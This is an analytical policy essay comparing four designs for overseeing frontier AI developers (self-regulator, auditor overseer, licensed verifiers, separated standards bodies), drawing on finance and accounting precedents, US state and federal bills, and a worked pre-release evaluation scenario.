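David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its duties impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies making many small custom models could not (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In October he had made a similar complaint about a bill he said Anthropic had written, which counted models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He claimed the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

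Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. Suppose a training run of that size costs $20 million today and the price of computing falls by 30% a year. After five years, the same run would cost about $3.4 million, which many start-ups could afford. An agency could raise the threshold over time, or lawmakers could add a minimum revenue, as California did for its full set of duties. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards, so an exemption for small companies would carry some risk.

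The charge is less convincing against the waiting period. That rule applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly burden the companies at the frontier. When Sacks accused Anthropic in July of using safety to protect its business, Amodei conceded that a ban on open models would shield American companies from competitors but said this "has never been my goal" (Quartz, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and asks why its chief executive should set the terms.

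Strictly speaking, the agency that Amodei wants can't suffer regulatory capture yet, because it doesn't exist. The danger would come once it had to license evaluators and decide whether to extend a wait that was costing a developer millions of dollars a day. Politicians could also misuse the agency. The order against Mythos came during a long dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was a safety decision or a reprisal. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help against both dangers, but they would also give companies more material for lawsuits.

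No such law is close to passing. VandeHei and Allen found no new legislation in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any bill in the new Congress will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

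## Institutional designs compared

Most plans for an American AI overseer borrow from finance, where private organisations have done regulatory work under government supervision for decades. Four designs have serious backers. In the first, an industry funds a body to regulate itself. In the second, a board inspects the auditors that companies hire. In the third, a government licenses private firms to check AI systems. In the fourth, separate organisations write the standards, build the test tools and do the testing. A country could combine several of these designs, as already happens in accounting.

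### A self-regulator like FINRA

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. Member firms' fees cover most of its costs, and its board has more public than industry members. It can demand a member firm's records and bar people from the business for refusing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, approves its rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers.

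FINRA needs SEC supervision to use its strongest powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and the court doubted that a private body could do that on its own.

FINRA's record is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned its predecessor about investments sold by Allen Stanford's brokerage. The investments turned out to be a $7 billion fraud, which collapsed only in 2009. The SEC was also slow to act. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects more recent complaints. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but used it on none in the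 first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label.

On 14 July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a similar body for AI. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class".
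2. Developers voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

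Industry would probably provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret. He suggests updating the tests every quarter at first. Quarterly updates would be hard under FINRA's procedures, because the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a proposed rule. A supervisor would therefore have to approve the method for choosing tests and leave the individual tests to the body.

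The proposal was popular with people who rarely agree. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the scheme compulsory. Kahn adds that a condition of sale wouldn't apply to a model that a country built only for its own military.

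Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a version under the SEC, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) reports that by September the Treasury's version would have answered to a Treasury official instead. After the draft executive order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that the working group had considered well-known figures for chief executive but the authority's enforcement powers remained undefined. The three companies don't appear to have announced a launch by early December.

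The planned authority would be funded like FINRA but lack the features that give FINRA its power. No law would require developers to join, and no federal agency would approve its rules or hear appeals. It would also have less protection from antitrust law. A private association writes the National Electrical Code, which many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court later held that the steel companies weren't immune from an antitrust suit. If the Standards Authority's criteria burdened open models, their developers might sue on similar grounds. Coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis suggests his body could do, would be even riskier without a law authorizing it, since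 agreements among competitors to produce less are usually illegal.

Critics of self-regulation doubt that any body will be strict with the companies that fund it. Defenders can point to American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares its ratings with the utilities' chief executives. A second accident at any plant could have closed all of them, so each utility had reason to care about the worst performer. In early 1988 INPO told Philadelphia Electric's board that the company's management was to blame for serious problems at its Peach Bottom plant, and the top executives soon left. But the federal regulator had already shut the plant down after finding operators asleep. Utilities took INPO's criticism seriously because the government could close a reactor, and no such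 regulator backs the planned Standards Authority.

### An overseer of auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The large American accounting firms then checked one another's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the time Enron failed. In 2002 Congress replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

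The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, exactly two of whom must be, or have been, certified public accountants. It also approves the board's standards and its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokerages. Kalkar and colleagues note that those that don't pay can face legal action, so a company can't punish the board by withholding money. The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

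When inspectors reviewed a selection of financial audits in 2022, they found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in about 40% of them. The figure rose to 46% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms it was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Such a deficiency doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong, and the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors deliberately choose many riskier ones. But financial auditors have experience, detailed standards and a century of practice to draw on, which AI auditors don't have.

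There is fair evidence that inspections help. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, based on whether the auditors worked in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups of countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is less clean than the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors.

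A right of access can reveal serious problems, as it did in China. The country kept PCAOB inspectors out for more than a decade. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if this continued, and two years later the inspectors gained access. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audit files they reviewed, at two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

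Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB staff who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG, or hoped to, gave it confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. The board must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems but leaves investors uninformed in the meantime.

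In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards. Until it exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of how good AI audits are. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), by David Manheim and colleagues, had argued that a permanent board should develop and revise auditing standards, because issuing more of them could do harm if they were inconsistent and soon out of date.

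An audit standard, however, differs from a safety standard. The PCAOB decides how an auditor should check a company's accounts, while another private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, decides what the accounts must show. For the nerve agent test, an audit board could require auditors to check that the tested model is the one on sale, but the board would not have to decide whether one failure in 1,000 requests is acceptable.

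Gadinis wants a second board for that job. He observes that California is arranging for inspectors without having settled what standards they should apply. His model is international accounting. The profession founded a standards committee in 1973 that was "a club" for a quarter of a century. After pressure from the SEC, a new board replaced it in 2001, with full-time members who had to give up their ties to firms. A foundation they didn't control paid their salaries. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Since 2009, a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions.

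He prefers this to a federal agency because, by his account, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves every agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. But private boards can also yield to political pressure. In October 2008 the European Union threatened to override one of the international board's rules, and the board changed it without its usual consultation. The change let banks avoid reporting some of their losses. The PCAOB is also exposed to political pressure through the SEC, which has forced out two PCAOB chairs since 2021.

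The hardest problem for an AI version is that there would be few auditors. An overseer can credibly threaten to revoke an auditor's licence when clients can go elsewhere. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms, and when KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million, partly because they were concerned about losing another firm. If only three firms could audit frontier developers, closing one would leave two. Supporters could reply that an overseer has milder penalties, such as barring the responsible partner or stopping a firm from taking new clients. It could also accredit specialists for part of an audit, so that more firms could enter.

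An overseer also leaves the client largely free to choose its auditor. In the auditor's inequality, inspections raise p, the chance of being caught, and penalties raise L, but neither changes q, the chance that a disappointed client goes elsewhere. Congress recognised this in 2002 and took the choice of auditor away from a company's managers, but gave it to a committee of the company's board.

### Licensed verifiers

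The theory behind licensed verifiers comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that governments know what the public wants but lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Their proposal has the following parts:

1. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers.
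2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy regulatory services from one of them.
4. The private regulators compete to find methods that are cheaper or work better.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark's design keeps the decision about acceptable risk with elected officials, but companies will be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice lax regulators, which it could do for common failures such as rude answers. Rare disasters are harder to detect. If a lax regulator with three clients let each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, there would still be an 86% chance (0.99^15) of no catastrophe in five years, and the regulator's record would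 then look as good as any other's. The government would have to inspect the regulator's methods, which takes technical skill that the design was supposed to let it do without.

Europe's system for certifying medical devices is a cautionary example. Manufacturers choose and pay a "notified body", a private firm approved by a national authority, to certify their riskier products. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the rules at the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or check business records. EU law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

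American AI laws adopt parts of this design, but most of them license the verifier without requiring anyone to use one.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers have a check? | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; designation rules due by 2028 | No | A court can consider an audit but needn't treat it as decisive |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | None specified |
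| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | No; a pilot with up to five verifiers | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers | A public report, with fines for skipping the audit |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee in the US House | Yes, every year for large developers and every six months for very large ones | Verifiers judge whether very large developers' plans are adequate |
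| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Developers must report hazards that verifiers find |

California's law started out closer to a regulatory market. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version required courts in injury and property damage lawsuits to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops that presumption. It also lets the company being assessed pay the verifier, at market rates and regardless of the result. Prospective verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, so a verifier could write much of the standard it applies. The state must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

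Illinois is the only state in the table that requires an audit. A developer that fails to get one faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own published framework, so the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

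The requirement that auditors be "financially independent" looks narrower in a pre-enactment text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That version bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still hires and pays the auditor. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require her to read them on its premises and restrict the notes she takes. A later reviewer may therefore find little record of the auditor's reasoning.

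The FRONTIER Act would go further. It defines a "very large" developer as one that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over three years, according to the office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds, but a change would take at least 180 days to take effect, according to PolicyRisk. The department would also license the verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence from the AI industry. According to BillTrack50's summary, ordinary large developers would need only an audit of whether they follow their own plans. For very large developers, verifiers would judge whether the plans reduce catastrophic risk enough, which is partly a value judgement. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will lapse in early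 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Supporters of the bill cite those tiers to answer the charge that it would crush small companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin said it covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics of the earlier discussion draft complained of its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. That draft would have made CAISI the licensing body, so the licensing scheme could have been no more independent than CAISI itself. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, has since resigned after about three months. The administration had already dropped its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. In November Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless*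 (2026) described an agency without a permanent head.

### Separate bodies for standards, tools and tests

In a July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body inspired by FINRA could be reasonable, but they would divide its work among separate organisations. One would write the specifications without industry funding. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research institute that can handle classified material, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

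The article's objection to an ordinary self-regulator is that a majority of public members on its board may not protect it, because those members' own interests can change over time ("composition drift"). If the organisations were separate, their money and work would still be cleanly divided even if one board weakened.

Under the article's proposal, companies would commit money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years in a single agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw the money or the access. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. Because models change so fast, the evaluators would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of its score on a particular day. Allied governments and public interest groups would also have reserved seats, since foreign regulators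 may not trust an American body that industry pays for.

Tools and standards are hard to keep separate. In 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety benchmark that grades chatbots from poor to excellent. A system earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the benchmark's rules. MLCommons chose that threshold and defined what counts as breaking a rule. If every evaluator used the tool, an industry-funded organisation would in effect be setting the standard, which the design tries to prevent. The specification body could reduce this influence by supplying the grading rules and requiring the tool to report raw counts of failures.

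Neutral funding may be easier to find than it seems, because writing standards is cheap compared with testing. Thirty specialists at $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year, which is close to CAISI's whole reported budget, but a foundation or a government could afford it. The rule against industry money may also be stricter than necessary. The American accounting standards board gets much of its income from a compulsory fee on listed companies, and a fixed levy on AI companies could work the same way.

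Industry will probably reply that people without recent experience building frontier models will write bad specifications. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let companies lend engineers to work on the shared tools, and the specification body could hear evidence from those engineers without giving them a vote.

### The designs side by side

The table describes each design as its main proponents would build it. Individual laws differ, as the American examples show.

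| | Self-regulator | Overseer of auditors | Licensed verifiers | Separated functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety standard | The body, at first with developers' help | Somebody else; the overseer writes audit standards | The government sets goals, and verifiers choose methods | A specification body with no industry money |
| Who pays | Developers | A compulsory fee for the overseer; developers pay auditors | Usually the developer being checked | Neutral funders for standards, industry for tools |
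| Who appoints | In FINRA's case, a board with a public majority; undecided for the Standards Authority | A public agency, as the SEC does for the PCAOB | A public agency licenses, and the developer usually chooses | Undecided, with seats for allies and public interest groups |
| Data access | By permission until a law makes it compulsory | Auditors' files by right, but not the model itself | By right in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act; otherwise by contract | By a multiyear contract tied to funding |
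| Authority | Criticism or expulsion; possibly a condition of sale later | Penalties for bad auditors | From evidence in court to a compulsory audit | None over releases unless a law adds it |
| Speed | Fast while voluntary, slower once an agency approves the rules | Slow, since inspections follow audits | Moderate, with checks every six or 12 months | Slow to set up, then quick if the tools are ready |

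Only the separated design guarantees that people without industry money write the safety standard. The design with an overseer of auditors is supported by the best evidence from another field, but that evidence concerns the quality of checking. A government could combine the two designs by having a neutral body write the specification, licensed firms test against it, and an overseer inspect those firms. That would require at least three institutions in a field where it is already hard to staff one.

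### A release in ten days

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. The relevant standard requires evaluators to run 3,000 disguised requests about nerve agents without a failure, and to test what the model can explain with its safeguards off. So far they have run 1,500 requests, and the model refused them all. The developer hasn't given them a version without safeguards. The evaluators therefore report that the evidence is insufficient to support a claim that the model is safe, though they haven't found it dangerous.

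Half of the missing evidence is easy to get, since an expert who spends two minutes per answer could grade another 1,500 in 50 hours. Until then, the clean results show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500. The other half, a test without safeguards, depends on the developer, which may not want to hand over the most dangerous version of its model during the busiest week of the year.

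Under the planned Standards Authority, the developer could probably release on schedule. Other members could criticise it, or perhaps expel it, but nobody outside would have to act on the report. Hassabis's body would be no stronger in its voluntary stage. Once passing became compulsory, an insufficient result would stop the release because it wouldn't count as a pass. But rival developers might then sit on the board that decides whether to grant an extension. If the applicant loses $20 million in revenue for each day of delay, some of that will go to its competitors, so they should have no vote.

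An overseer of auditors wouldn't see the model before release, but it would already have influenced an auditor whose client was pressing her to sign. She would know that inspectors might ask for her evidence the following year, and that an incomplete test would be hard to explain. In finance, an auditor who can't get enough evidence issues a "disclaimer of opinion", and the SEC doesn't accept a listed company's annual accounts with a disclaimer attached. But no American law requires an auditor's opinion before an AI release, so the developer could go ahead without one.

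With licensed verifiers, the outcome depends on where the developer operates and which bill has passed. California and Connecticut don't require a check, though a victim's lawyer might later use the report in court. In Illinois, the yearly audit isn't tied to a release. By release day, the developer must publish a summary of its own risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't clearly require the developer to disclose that the evaluators were dissatisfied, but a summary implying they approved could count as misleading. Under the FRONTIER Act, the release could fall between two six-monthly assessments. The government could block a dangerous model, but an insufficient result doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

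In a regulatory market, the developer would also be tempted to switch verifiers. It could dismiss its verifier on day nine and hire one that considered 1,500 requests enough. It would help to require that an unfinished evaluation follow the model to the next verifier, and to keep a public record of that evaluation. Under the scheme Kalkar and colleagues propose, the record would show "insufficient evidence" as the official result and describe the missing access.

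The separated design deals best with the technical part of the problem. The specification already states what is missing, and the shared tools could finish the remaining requests within days. The multiyear agreement should also oblige the developer to supply the version without safeguards. If the developer asked the specification body to accept 1,500 requests this once, the body would have no financial reason to agree. But the design doesn't give anyone the power to postpone the release, so a developer willing to break its agreement could still go ahead.

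In all four designs, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is safe, missing evidence delays the release. If the government must show that the model is dangerous, the release can proceed without that evidence, so the developer has a reason not to produce it.

A rough calculation shows why the developer's own judgement isn't enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, an unsafe release would cause $10 billion of damage, and three more weeks of testing would catch the problem 80% of the time. Waiting then prevents an expected $800 million of damage, at a cost of $420 million in lost revenue. If the developer would have to pay for only 30% of the damage, waiting saves it just $240 million, so it does better by releasing. From the public's point of view, the delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is unsafe is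 above about 5%, but the developer would wait only above 17.5%. (The figures are invented, and lost revenue overstates the cost to society because some customers will simply buy later.)

A standard could make limited release the default when evidence is insufficient. The developer in the example would earn some revenue from day ten, and the evaluators would have time to finish. The standard would also have to limit the number of early users, or a developer could call a release to ten million customers a trial. Gadinis reports that in April 2026 Anthropic decided its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It widened access in July, after the federal government had agreed.
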